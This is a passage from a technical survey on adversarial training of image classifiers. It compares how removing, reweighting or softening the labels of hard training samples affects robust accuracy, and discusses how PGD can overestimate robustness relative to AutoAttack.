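Researchers could test this directly by asking many people to label the same training images before and after attacks from different stages of training. They could then calculate the total variation distance for each image and check whether it rises when robust overfitting begins. The label distributions used in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) already provide the pre-attack labels for CIFAR-10's test images.

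## Can problematic samples make a model look more robust than it is?

Researchers measure a network's robustness by attacking it, so a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Hard training samples can cause exactly this problem. Dong and colleagues found that networks trained on them are harder for PGD to attack, even when a stronger attack succeeds. They measure the effect as

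overestimation gap = robust accuracy under ten-step PGD − robust accuracy under AutoAttack

The gap was 3.95 points for their network with plain PGD training on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack also misses some adversarial examples, so the true overestimate may be larger.

### How a gradient attack goes wrong

PGD works well if the loss keeps rising all the way to the worst perturbation, but it can get stuck if the loss surface has many small peaks and dips.

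Suppose there are two classes and the attacker may change a single colour value by up to eight units. The network is wrong once its loss exceeds 0.69.

| Change in the value | −8 | −3 | 0 | +2 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

An attack that starts at 0 with steps of two units moves left, because the loss rises in that direction. It reaches −2 and then jumps back and forth between −4 and −2, across the small peak at −3, even if it runs for a thousand steps. The network still classifies the image correctly at both points, so the image is counted as robust, although a change of +8 would cause a misclassification. A random start at +4 would succeed, but a real image has thousands of values, and every random start may lead to a peak too low to cause an error.

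The attack has a gradient to follow here, unlike in the failure that Croce and Hein traced to overconfident networks, but the gradient points in the wrong direction. AutoAttack is less affected because it combines several kinds of attack, one of which doesn't use gradients.

### Removing hard samples shrinks the gap

Dong and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet as they removed more and more training images. The gap shrank significantly when they removed the hardest images first, but stayed about the same when they removed images at random.

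In their five repeated runs on CIFAR-10, models trained on the full training set had no clear advantage over models trained on the easiest 80% under AutoAttack, Square Attack or RayS, or on adversarial examples generated using a separate network. But they were about two points ahead under PGD, whether it ran for ten steps or 1,000.

Lee and colleagues' results from their removal experiments support the same conclusion. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between robust accuracy under PGD and under Adaptive Auto Attack, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

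| Dataset | PGD training, all images | PGD training, hardest 10% removed | TRADES, all images | TRADES, hardest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.64 | 3.62 | 4.38 | 3.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.46 | 3.59 | 5.14 | 4.52 |
| SVHN | 17.68 | 14.65 | 11.68 | 12.48 |
| STL-10 | 3.37 | 2.12 | 3.11 | 2.48 |

The gap shrank in seven of the eight cases, but there is no comparison with random removal here. The gap also depends strongly on the perturbation budget. For PGD training on all of CIFAR-10, it was 0.16 points at 2/255 and 0.64 points at 4/255.

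A gap of a few points between attacks is enough to reverse a result. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, removing the hardest 10% of training images lowered robust accuracy by 0.26 points under PGD but raised it by 0.76 points under the stronger attack. Someone who tested only with PGD would have concluded that the hard images were useful.

### The competing-classes experiment

Dong and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from hard images that look alike but belong to different classes. They trained a network on 10,000 easy CIFAR-10 images, balanced across the classes, and 500 hard ones from selected classes.

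Adding hard aeroplanes or hard ships alone raised the gap slightly, but adding both raised it substantially, mostly because of the test images of ships. Adding hard horses with either hard aeroplanes or hard ships had no significant effect, and neither did adding easy images of aeroplanes and ships.

An attack on an image normally works by adding features of another class. Some images are ambiguous, though, such as a grey shape against a blue background that could be an aeroplane or a ship. If the training set contains similar grey shapes with both labels, the attack has to push some of them towards "ship" and others towards "aeroplane" from nearly the same starting point. Dong and colleagues argue that this makes the attack worse at finding the features that would fool the network.

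The control with horses shows that the number of hard images alone doesn't explain the result. But the experiment covers only one pair of similar classes, and Dong and colleagues did not measure the shape of the loss surface. They also don't explain why the ships were affected so much more than the aeroplanes.

They also suggest a geometric cause, that the regions an attacker can reach around hard images of different classes may overlap. These regions are unlikely to overlap in pixel values, because different photographs almost never lie that close together, so the overlap would have to be between the features that the network extracts.

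### GAIRAT

If hard samples cause PGD to overestimate robustness, a training method that emphasises them should look more robust under PGD than it is. Dong and colleagues tested two such methods, GAIRAT and MART.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced GAIRAT, observes that even large networks struggle to fit all their training images under attack. It argues that a network's limited capacity should therefore go to images near the decision boundary, where attacks succeed easily.

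GAIRAT estimates the distance to the boundary during the usual PGD attack. Before each of the K steps, it checks whether the network still classifies the image correctly, and κ is the number of times it does. An image that the network gets wrong from the start normally has κ = 0, and one that withstands the whole attack has κ = K. In the version that Dong and colleagues used, the weight of the image's loss is

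w = (1 + tanh(5 · (1 − 2κ/K)))/2

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1. For a ten-step attack, the weights are:

| κ | 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) | Weight w | Weight after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.99995 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | −5 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The last column scales the weights to average 1, as GAIRAT does, for a batch of just these three images. The image nearest the boundary counts about 22,000 times as much as the one that withstood the attack, so the easiest images have almost no effect on training. An appendix by Dong and colleagues says that images far from the boundary get larger weights, but their formula contradicts this, and *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) also describes a weight that never increases with distance.

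### MART

MART emphasises hard samples less strongly. The 2020 survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* describes the experiment behind MART. MART's designers trained a network with PGD and selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified. When they left these images unperturbed during adversarial training, the final robustness dropped drastically. Doing the same with an equal number of correctly classified images had only a slight effect.

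This need not contradict the removal experiments, because leaving a hard image unperturbed is different from removing it. The network still has to fit the image, and without an attack it can use non-robust features to do so.

For each image, MART minimises

−log p_y(x + δ) − log(1 − p_c(x + δ)) + 6 · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

where p_y is the probability of the labelled class and c is the most probable other class. The first two terms reward a correct answer under attack and penalise a strong rival. The last is the TRADES penalty for predictions that change, multiplied by 1 − p_y(x). The factor of 6 is the usual setting, which *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) takes from the original MART paper. If the network gives the label of the unaltered image a probability of 0.9, the penalty has a weight of 0.6. At a probability of 0.2, the weight is 4.8, eight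 times as much.

### How the two methods fared

Dong and colleagues compared GAIRAT with plain PGD training, and compared MART with TRADES, using all the training images. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| Method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack | Square Attack | RayS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.07 | 51.04 | 48.12 | 56.19 | 56.86 | 3.95 |
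| GAIRAT | 59.51 | 59.33 | 32.34 | 41.98 | 44.17 | 27.17 |
| TRADES | 52.56 | 51.75 | 48.58 | 55.20 | 55.63 | 3.98 |
| MART | 53.81 | 53.39 | 46.57 | 52.76 | 53.45 | 7.24 |

GAIRAT appears 7.44 points more robust than plain PGD training under ten-step PGD, but it is 15.78 points worse under AutoAttack. MART scores 1.25 points higher than TRADES under ten-step PGD and 2.01 points lower under AutoAttack. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowers GAIRAT's score by only 0.18 points, so a longer attack does not reveal that its robustness is overestimated.

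Square Attack and RayS do expose this false robustness. They have no access to gradients, so they should normally succeed less often than the PGD attack. This holds for models trained with PGD or TRADES, but both attacks succeed far more often than PGD against models trained with GAIRAT, and slightly more often against those trained with MART.

Lee and colleagues' results show the same pattern for MART in a larger network. MART scored higher than TRADES under PGD (59.05% vs. 58.46%) but lower under Adaptive Auto Attack (52.19% vs. 54.08%).

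### A second test of GAIRAT

The size of GAIRAT's fall in the experiment by Dong and colleagues may depend on their settings. They seem to have used unequal weights from the start, while the original method allows for an initial period in which all images count equally. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) found a smaller but still serious fall in an independent test, reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with GAIRAT's public code and attacked it with a modified PGD that multiplies the class scores by 10 before computing the loss. This multiplication is part of the attack and does not change the network.

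The multiplication lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy from 53.76% under 20-step PGD to 43.89%. It weakened the attack on a network with plain adversarial training, raising that network's robust accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61%. GAIRAT leads the plain network by seven percentage points under 20-step PGD, but trails it by almost three when each network is judged by the more damaging of the two attacks.

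Multiplying the scores probably strengthens the attack by changing its direction. Suppose a network gives an image of a deer scores of 1.0 for "deer", 0.9 for "horse" and 0 for "ship". The probabilities are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, so the gradient pushes the image partly towards "ship", even though that score is unlikely to become the highest. After multiplication by 10, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero, and the attack concentrates on "horse". Ordinary PGD would therefore overestimate the robustness of a network that spreads its probabilities widely, as GAIRAT's may do.

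Hitaj and colleagues blame the uneven weighting of the loss, which makes the network neglect some images, whereas Dong and colleagues blame the emphasis on hard images. The loss-scaling version of MLCAT, which does roughly the opposite of GAIRAT, also did well under PGD and badly under AutoAttack. Hard images therefore can't be the only cause of large gaps between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy.

GAIRAT's low accuracy under AutoAttack may also have a simpler cause. Lee and colleagues found that a network loses robustness when the easiest images are left out at the end of training, and GAIRAT gives these images almost no weight. The original GAIRAT network, which was also trained on many extra images, reached 59% under AutoAttack, so more data may compensate for this loss.

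### The discrepancy on SVHN

Recent work on hard samples still has this problem. Lee and colleagues propose a form of label smoothing that makes the labels of harder images less certain. The table gives robust accuracy on SVHN after PGD training at 8/255.

| Treatment | PGD | Adaptive Auto Attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.88% | 35.20% | 17.68 |
| Hardest 10% removed | 55.52% | 40.87% | 14.65 |
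| Same smoothing for all images | 66.20% | 38.44% | 27.76 |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 76.53% | 42.01% | 34.52 |

Smoothing by difficulty appears to add 23.65 points under PGD but adds only 6.81 under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker. To reduce the effect, they used the softened labels only to update the network and the original labels to generate the attacks. They attribute the remaining effect to the combination of SVHN, PGD training and label smoothing, and consider the 6.81-point gain genuine.

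This gain is probably real, at least in part, but it starts from a poor baseline. Under the stronger attack, even the best PGD-trained network in the table is more than five points behind TRADES without smoothing. With TRADES, smoothing by difficulty slightly narrowed the gap in accuracy between the two attacks, from 11.68 to 10.35 points, which suggests that smoothing alone does not inflate the robustness measured with PGD.

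The evidence for smoothing by difficulty is better on CIFAR-10. Smoothing raised the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks by 1.99 points under PGD, 2.23 under Adaptive Auto Attack and 1.01 under RayS. Lee and colleagues report RayS results only for CIFAR-10, although an attack that doesn't use gradients would be most informative on SVHN.

### How to test a profiling method

Dong and colleagues recommend testing any method that treats training samples differently against a wide variety of attacks. For data profiling, the results above suggest the following tests:

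- Run AutoAttack or a comparably strong attack on every dataset for which the method claims a gain, and report the PGD result next to it. If the gap is much larger than the baseline's, the PGD gain is suspect.
- Run an attack without gradients, such as Square Attack or RayS. If it fools the network more often than PGD does, the gradients are misleading.
- Repeat PGD with the class scores multiplied by several constants, especially if the method changes the labels or the weights of the loss.
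- If the method removes samples, remove the same number at random for comparison, and train each network several times. Choose the epoch to test with separate validation images, using a strong attack, because PGD may favour the epoch at which it is most easily misled.

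## Is it better to soften, reweight or remove problematic samples?

In the few direct comparisons, softening the labels of hard samples has produced more robust networks than removing the samples or lowering their weight, and has reduced standard accuracy less. The advantage is about one percentage point, and much of the evidence comes from groups testing their own methods.

Removal needs a cut-off, and the best cut-off changes with the dataset and the perturbation budget. It also treats images on either side of the cut-off very differently, even if their difficulty scores differ by a single epoch. Lee and colleagues first tried keeping the hardest images but giving the labelled class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. This raised robust accuracy about as much as removal did and lowered standard accuracy less. However, the same smoothing lowered robust accuracy when they applied it to easy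 images, so they still needed a cut-off between hard and easy images.

### Smoothing labels by difficulty

Their solution, difficulty proportional label smoothing, has no cut-off. It softens every label by an amount that depends on how hard the image is:

1. Train as usual for 90 epochs and record each image's accumulated 0–1 loss, a(x).
2. Rescale the counts so that the easiest image scores 0 and the hardest scores 1: S(x) = (a(x) − lowest count)/(highest count − lowest count).
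3. Give the labelled class the probability t(x) = 1 − (1 − λ) · S(x), and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Continue adversarial training with the new labels.

The setting λ is the probability that the labelled class keeps for the hardest image. Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 0.6, and the counts run from 2 to 90.

| Epochs misclassified | S | Labelled class | Each of the nine other classes |
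|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 46 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.022 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.044 |

Lee and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. With PGD training, the labelled class then kept an average probability of 0.897, so the average S was only about 0.2 and most labels changed little.

They also offer a proof that t(x) should be proportional to the strength of the sample's robust feature. It extends their memorisation model so that each sample has a robust feature of strength α and a memorisation feature of strength γ. With a sign in the appendix corrected, the proof chooses the labels that minimise

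Σᵢ (2tᵢ − 1) · (γᵢ − αᵢ), with every tᵢ between 0.5 and 1

This sum is linear in each tᵢ, so it is smallest when each tᵢ is at an end of its range, at 1 if the robust feature is stronger and 0.5 if the memorisation feature is. With two classes, a probability of 0.5 gives no information about the label, so this solution is equivalent to removing some samples and leaving the others unchanged. Proportional labels would be the best choice only under a different constraint, such as a fixed sum of squares for the tᵢ. The argument for gradual softening therefore depends on the experiments, and on the fact that nobody can measure difficulty precisely enough to choose a good cut-off.

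### Softening compared with removal

To compare the treatments fairly, Lee and colleagues kept the set-up from their late-removal experiments and continued training from epoch 90 with one of four treatments. The uniform smoothing in the table softens every image's label by the same amount, and gives the labelled class about the same average probability as smoothing by difficulty does. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and robust accuracy is measured under Adaptive Auto Attack.

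| Dataset | Treatment | PGD, standard | PGD, robust | TRADES, standard | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% | 84.07% | 54.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 86.32% | 54.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing by difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 62.88% | 27.36% | 60.78% | 28.05% |
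| CIFAR-100 | Hardest 10% removed | 62.28% | 28.05% | 60.61% | 29.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform smoothing | 63.02% | 27.67% | 62.43% | 27.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothing by difficulty | 62.95% | 29.33% | 63.32% | 29.68% |
| STL-10 | None | 66.95% | 33.12% | 66.40% | 33.16% |
| STL-10 | Hardest 10% removed | 66.75% | 33.15% | 65.39% | 34.91% |
| STL-10 | Uniform smoothing | 66.90% | 32.05% | 66.49% | 33.99% |
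| STL-10 | Smoothing by difficulty | 66.16% | 34.75% | 65.63% | 36.06% |

Smoothing by difficulty gave the highest robust accuracy in all six comparisons, 1.1 to 2.9 points above no treatment and 0.6 to 1.6 points above removal. Standard accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 points, and on CIFAR-100 with TRADES it rose by 2.5. Uniform smoothing had little consistent effect, so the benefit seems to come from concentrating the softening on hard images. The two kinds of smoothing were not quite matched on CIFAR-100 with PGD training, where the average probability of the labelled class was 0.862 with smoothing by difficulty and 0.900 with uniform smoothing.

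The comparison is a little unfair to removal. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, removing the hardest 20% of samples instead of 10% gave robust accuracy within 0.67 points of that from smoothing by difficulty, a difference that could be due to chance. But standard accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with smoothing, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Smoothing also worked better than removal at smaller perturbation budgets. At 2/255, where removal was harmful, smoothing by difficulty raised robust accuracy by 1.47 points with PGD training and 0.50 points with TRADES. At 4/255, the gains were 2.05 and 0.97 points.

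Lee and colleagues still had to choose λ, and they used values from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the dataset and training method. At least on CIFAR-10, the choice of λ matters less than the choice of a cut-off. With PGD training, robust accuracy was 54.03% at λ = 0.5, 54.29% at 0.3 and 53.92% at 0.1. Standard accuracy varied more, falling from 87.13% to 85.20% over the same range.

With PGD training on CIFAR-10, smoothing by difficulty improved robust accuracy on both hard and easy classes, whereas removal may help easy classes at the expense of hard ones. Robust accuracy rose from 35.98% to 39.44% on the five hard animal classes and from 67.62% to 68.66% on the other five.

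### Lowering the weight of hard samples

Reweighting keeps the original label and multiplies the loss of a hard image by a number below 1. Lee and colleagues tested this with the same difficulty scores. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy reached 53.20% and standard accuracy 86.10%, both about one point lower than with softened labels. With TRADES, they were 54.88% and 84.63%, again slightly worse than with softening.

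Lee and colleagues suggest that reweighting is less effective because the network still has to fit a label of full certainty. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the labelled class's score is p − t, where p is the network's probability for that class and t is the probability in the label. If p has reached 0.9 for a blurred deer and t is 1, the gradient is −0.1, so training still pushes p higher, and giving the sample a smaller positive weight only weakens that push.

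- With the original label and a weight of 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 · (0.9 − 1) = −0.05, so training still pushes the probability upwards.
- With a softened label of 0.6, the gradient is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, so training pushes the probability back down.

A lower weight slows the memorisation of the label, while a softer label sets a limit on it.

The timing of reweighting matters too. Liu and colleagues proposed a reweighting method for fast adversarial training and for fine-tuning with extra data. When Lee and colleagues applied the published code to ordinary PGD training, the network reached only 25.91% standard accuracy and 21.93% robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues introduced their own weights at epoch 90, when the network already classified most images correctly, which may be why those weights did not cause a similar failure.

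### Labels that follow the network's predictions

Smoothing by difficulty gives every wrong class the same small probability. The label for a blurred image of a deer gives "truck" as much probability as "horse", although a deer looks more like a horse. Several other methods, including automatic label calibration (described earlier), take the softened label from a network's predictions, which usually give "horse" a higher probability than "truck".

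Self-adaptive training replaces each label by a moving average. After an initial period of normal training, it updates the label in every epoch:

new label = α · old label + (1 − α) · current prediction

Suppose α is 0.9 and a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". If the network keeps giving "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, the label after ten epochs is 0.54 for "dog" and 0.39 for "cat". After 14 epochs, "cat" has the higher value. The method can correct a wrong label this way if the network has not yet memorised it.

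Temporal ensembling also averages past predictions, but it leaves the label as it is and adds a penalty for departing from the average. The version that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues designed for adversarial training minimises

L(f(x + δ), y) + w · ‖f(x + δ) − p̂‖²

where p̂ is the average prediction for the unaltered image. They increase w gradually up to 30. Suppose p̂ for the blurred deer is 0.6 for "deer", 0.3 for "horse" and 0.1 for "dog". If the network now predicts 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 under attack, the ordinary loss is only 0.05, but the squared distance is 0.20 and the penalty is about 6. If its prediction equals the average, the penalty is zero and the ordinary loss is 0.51. The network therefore has little reason to become certain about this image late in training.

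Distillation with weight averaging trains a new network on the original labels and the predictions of two other networks, one from standard training and one from adversarial training. The final classifier uses the average of the new network's parameters over many points in training.

Self-guided label refinement, which Yu and colleagues proposed in *Soften to Defend*, needs no second network. The label is

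r · p̄ + (1 − r) · y

where y is the original label and p̄ is a moving average of the network's predictions. Each new prediction in the average is itself a mixture of the predictions for the unaltered and the attacked image. Unlike in self-adaptive training, the original label never fades, because it always keeps a share of 1 − r. With the predictions left at their normal confidence, r = 0.2 worked best. Raising r to 0.8 lowered standard accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1% and robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3%, presumably because the network was then learning mostly from its own mistakes.

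Yu and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-18. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.7% to 51.2% at the best epoch and from 40.2% to 50.2% at the last. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 22.7% to 27.5% at the best epoch and from 18.1% to 26.7% at the last. Standard accuracy at the best epoch also rose by two to three points. With TRADES, robust accuracy at the best epoch rose less, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on CIFAR-100.

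### Do other groups find the same gains?

Two groups have compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with PGD training. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and tested it with AutoAttack, while Lee and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 and tested it with Adaptive Auto Attack. The table gives accuracy at the best epoch.

| Method | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, robust |
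|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 83.75% | 47.74% | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Uniform smoothing | 82.68% | 49.02% | – | – |
| Filtering by two networks | 81.94% | 49.60% | – | – |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81% | 50.21% | 86.94% | 52.94% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 50.59% | 85.83% | 52.84% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.84% | 50.42% | 88.28% | 53.49% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | – | – | 86.17% | 53.98% |
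| Smoothing by difficulty, with weight averaging | – | – | 87.14% | 55.91% |

Both groups found gains from self-adaptive training, temporal ensembling and distillation, so we can be fairly confident that these methods help. How much they help is less certain. Temporal ensembling added 2.85 points when tested by the group that adapted it to adversarial training, but 1.04 when Lee and colleagues ran the published code. The other two methods also produced smaller gains in the larger network.

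Lee and colleagues say that the larger networks trained for 200 epochs, but the baseline figures for the original labels are identical to those from their 110-epoch runs. A separate baseline trained with Liu and colleagues' code reached 51.81%, so any error is probably small, and it would not affect the comparisons between the other methods.

The ranking of the methods is much less reliable than the finding that they help. Temporal ensembling came first in one comparison and last among the softening methods in the other. Each group's own method came first in its own comparison, as did self-guided label refinement in *Soften to Defend*. Researchers usually know best how to tune the method they designed, so this pattern may reflect tuning as much as merit. The comparison by Yu and colleagues does not help settle the ranking, because its figures for temporal ensembling match those of Yinpeng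 Dong and colleagues after rounding, which suggests that they come from the same runs.

These gains from smoothing by difficulty and self-guided label refinement were all reported by the groups that proposed the methods. Both methods are therefore less well supported than the three that a second group has tested.

Weight averaging also complicates the comparison. It added 1.93 points to smoothing by difficulty, more than distillation with weight averaging gained over the original labels. In the larger network, much of the benefit of distillation with weight averaging may therefore come from averaging the parameters rather than from the labels. When both methods used averaging, smoothing by difficulty beat distillation by 2.42 points.

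The row for filtering compares a form of removal with softer labels. In co-teaching, the filtering method used, two networks train together and each selects small-loss images for the other to learn from. Filtering beat uniform smoothing and reduced the fall after the best epoch from 5.90 points to 1.11, but the three methods based on predictions were all more robust. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues attribute this to the images that filtering discards. The result also fits poorly with the MLCAT experiments, in which leaving out large-loss images did not stop robust overfitting.

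### Changing the attack or the penalty for each sample

A training method can also leave the labels alone and ask for less robustness on hard images. Ge and colleagues base their method on the finding that hard images matter mainly for standard accuracy and easy ones mainly for robustness. They give each image its own weight for the TRADES penalty:

λᵢ = λ_min + (λ_max − λ_min) · (rankᵢ − 1)/(M − 1)

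Here M is the number of training images, and rank 1 is the image whose correct class has received the lowest average probability from the network under attack. With λ_min = 1 and λ_max = 15, the hardest image gets a weight of 1, one in the middle gets 8 and the easiest gets 15. Plain TRADES usually gives every image a weight of 6. The ordinary loss is weighted equally for all images, so the network still learns the labels of the hard ones.

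Averaged over three runs, this gave better combinations of standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than varying a single weight for all images. Adding it to temporal ensembling also improved the results. Raising λ_max from 10 to 20 reduced robust overfitting, which suggests that more training on easy images can counteract this overfitting even when the hard images stay in the training set.

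Ge and colleagues keep a small penalty on the hard images and raise it a lot on the easy ones, so the total pressure towards robustness increases. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with the experiment behind MART, where leaving misclassified images unperturbed made the network much less robust.

They measured these trade-offs with 20-step PGD, which can be misleading for methods that treat samples differently. Their experiments with one-step attacks also include AutoAttack. In these experiments, each image has its own step size, which largely determines the size of its perturbation, so hard images receive weaker attacks. FastAT is a standard form of one-step training, and GradAlign adds a penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

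| Dataset | Method | Standard, one step size | Standard, own step sizes | AutoAttack, one step size | AutoAttack, own step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FastAT | 76.13% | 89.22% | 38.94% | 37.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | GradAlign | 75.96% | 76.50% | 38.41% | 40.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | FastAT | 48.47% | 61.29% | 16.93% | 16.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | GradAlign | 48.65% | 49.78% | 17.03% | 17.38% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FastAT | 34.72% | 61.03% | 9.64% | 11.92% |
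| Tiny-ImageNet | GradAlign | 35.54% | 53.36% | 11.28% | 12.61% |

With FastAT, individual step sizes prevented catastrophic overfitting for all 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Standard accuracy rose by at least 12.8 points, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by up to 1.7 points. Part of the gain may come from longer training, because the FastAT networks with a single step size were taken from before their robustness collapsed. Longer training can't explain the improvement with GradAlign, where individual step sizes raised both standard and robust accuracy on all three datasets. The gap between accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack grew by less than 0.1 points in every case, so individual step sizes do not seem to have inflated robust accuracy under PGD.

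Friendly adversarial training instead varies the number of attack steps for each image. Ge and colleagues report that it has higher standard accuracy than TRADES but lower robust accuracy. GAIRAT and MART emphasise hard images, the opposite of Ge and colleagues' method, and perform poorly under AutoAttack, as described earlier.

### Computation and rare samples

Most of these methods add little computation to adversarial training. Smoothing by difficulty needs one extra pass through the network for each unaltered image in the first 90 epochs, which is little compared with a ten-step attack. TRADES already includes that pass. Distillation with weight averaging is the exception, because it requires first training two other networks, one of them adversarially.

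The methods differ more in how they treat an image with a correct but unusual label, such as the aeroplane seen from below.

| Treatment | Extra computation | Unusual image, correct label | Clear image, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Small, if scored during training | The network stops learning from it | The error is gone |
| Lower weight | Small | Full label, less influence | The error remains, with less influence |
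| Smoothing by difficulty | Small | Correct class stays the most probable | Wrong class stays the most probable |
| Self-adaptive training | Small | Label may drift to another class | Label may drift to the correct class |
| Temporal ensembling | Small | Full label, with a penalty for certainty | Wrong label, with a penalty for certainty |
| Self-guided refinement, r = 0.2 | Small | Correct class keeps at least 0.8 | Wrong class keeps at least 0.8 |
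| Distillation with weight averaging | Two more networks | Depends on the other networks | Depends on the other networks |
| Weaker penalty or attack | Small | Full label, less robustness required | Full wrong label, less robustness required |

Methods that can overturn a label risk replacing correct labels on unusual images. If the network keeps classifying the aeroplane as a bird, self-adaptive training gradually changes its label to "bird", just as it changes the mislabelled cat's label from "dog" to "cat". Smoothing labels by difficulty avoids this mistake but can't correct wrong labels. With λ = 0.5, even the hardest cat labelled "dog" still has a probability of 0.5 for "dog" and less than 0.06 for "cat".

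The better choice probably depends on how many labels are wrong. In CIFAR-10, where about half a percent are wrong, an image that the network persistently misclassifies is more likely to be unusual or ambiguous than mislabelled, which favours keeping the original class as the most probable one in the label. In a web-collected dataset with 20% wrong labels, the network's prediction may often be a better guide to the correct class. The comparisons above all used the ordinary labels of the standard datasets and measured accuracy on the whole test set or by class, so they do not show how well any of these methods preserves what a network learns from rare images.

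## Does profiling still help with larger models, more data and less computing time?

The benefit of removing hard images shrinks in larger networks and disappears when the training set includes a million generated images. Using weaker attacks on hard images has worked better than removing them. Profiling can also save computing time, but only if the scoring itself takes little time, and the largest savings with adversarial training come from runs whose robust accuracy was low throughout.

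### Larger networks

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of network size by removing the hardest 20% of CIFAR-10 before PGD training of Wide ResNets. They varied the depth of the networks and kept the width at ten times that of the basic design. Removal raised robust accuracy most in the shallowest networks. The gain shrank as depth increased, and in the 34-layer network, WideResNet-34-10, removal lowered robust accuracy. They attribute this to capacity, because a small network struggles to learn robustness at all, while a large one can presumably fit the hard images as well as the easy ones.

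Lee and colleagues, however, found gains from removal in a WideResNet-28-10, which is only six layers shallower. The two experiments also differ in ways other than depth.

| | Dong and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-28-10 |
| Training budget | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| Images removed | Hardest 20% | Hardest 10% or 20% |
| Time of removal | Before training | Epoch 90 |
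| Network that ranked the images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
| Effect on robust accuracy | Loss | Gain of 0.76 or 1.56 points |

The training budget can't easily explain the loss, because Dong and colleagues found that removal helps more at larger budgets. The timing of the removal might explain it, since only Lee and colleagues' network learned from the hard images before they were removed. The difficulty ranking may also matter. Small and large networks largely agree on which images are harder, but a large network may be able to learn many of the images that a ResNet-18 can't, so the hardest 20% for the small network could include images that are useful to the large one.

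The results therefore don't contradict each other. To separate the effects, someone would have to train both networks at both budgets and remove the same images at either time.

### Pseudo-labelled and generated images

The most robust networks for CIFAR-10 train on far more than its 50,000 images. The extra images are either unlabelled photographs or the output of a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into new images resembling its training data. In robust self-training, a classifier trained in the standard way labels the photographs, and adversarial training then uses these pseudo-labels like ordinary labels. *PUMA* (Maroto and Frossard, 2024) reports that robustness on CIFAR-10 keeps improving even with 50 million generated images, a thousand times the original training set.

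Dong and colleagues cite earlier findings that adding images unrelated to the original dataset can lower robustness. They also describe a common filter, which keeps an extra image only if a classifier gives its predicted class a high probability. This is a form of data profiling that uses one of the difficulty scores described earlier. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.95 for "ship" and another 0.40, the filter keeps the first and drops the second. The dropped image may have a wrong pseudo-label, or it may show an unusual ship. Losing a good extra image matters less than losing one from the original dataset because more extra images are available, but a strict filter could remove unusual ships altogether.

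Lee and colleagues tested whether label smoothing by difficulty still helps when training includes extra unlabelled images. They scored each of these images by dividing the number of training iterations by the number of correct predictions, so harder images score higher. Smoothing raised the robust accuracy of robust self-training from 57.26% to 57.81% under Adaptive Auto Attack and lowered standard accuracy from 84.82% to 84.43%. The 0.55-point gain in robust accuracy is about half the 1.11 points that smoothing added to TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. Neither comparison used repeated runs, so the difference between the gains could be partly chance.

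### Removing images from a larger training set

Maroto and Frossard tested removing training samples on CIFAR-10 with one million additional images generated by a diffusion model. They trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each and averaged its parameters over training. Each epoch used 70% generated and 30% original images, so a generated image appeared about 14 times during training and an original one about 120 times.

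An image's difficulty is the share of epochs in which a network misclassifies it. The hard images, which were removed, were the 12% misclassified in every epoch. The easy images were the 22% misclassified in less than 2% of epochs. Robust accuracy is measured under the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient attack that compares the class scores directly.

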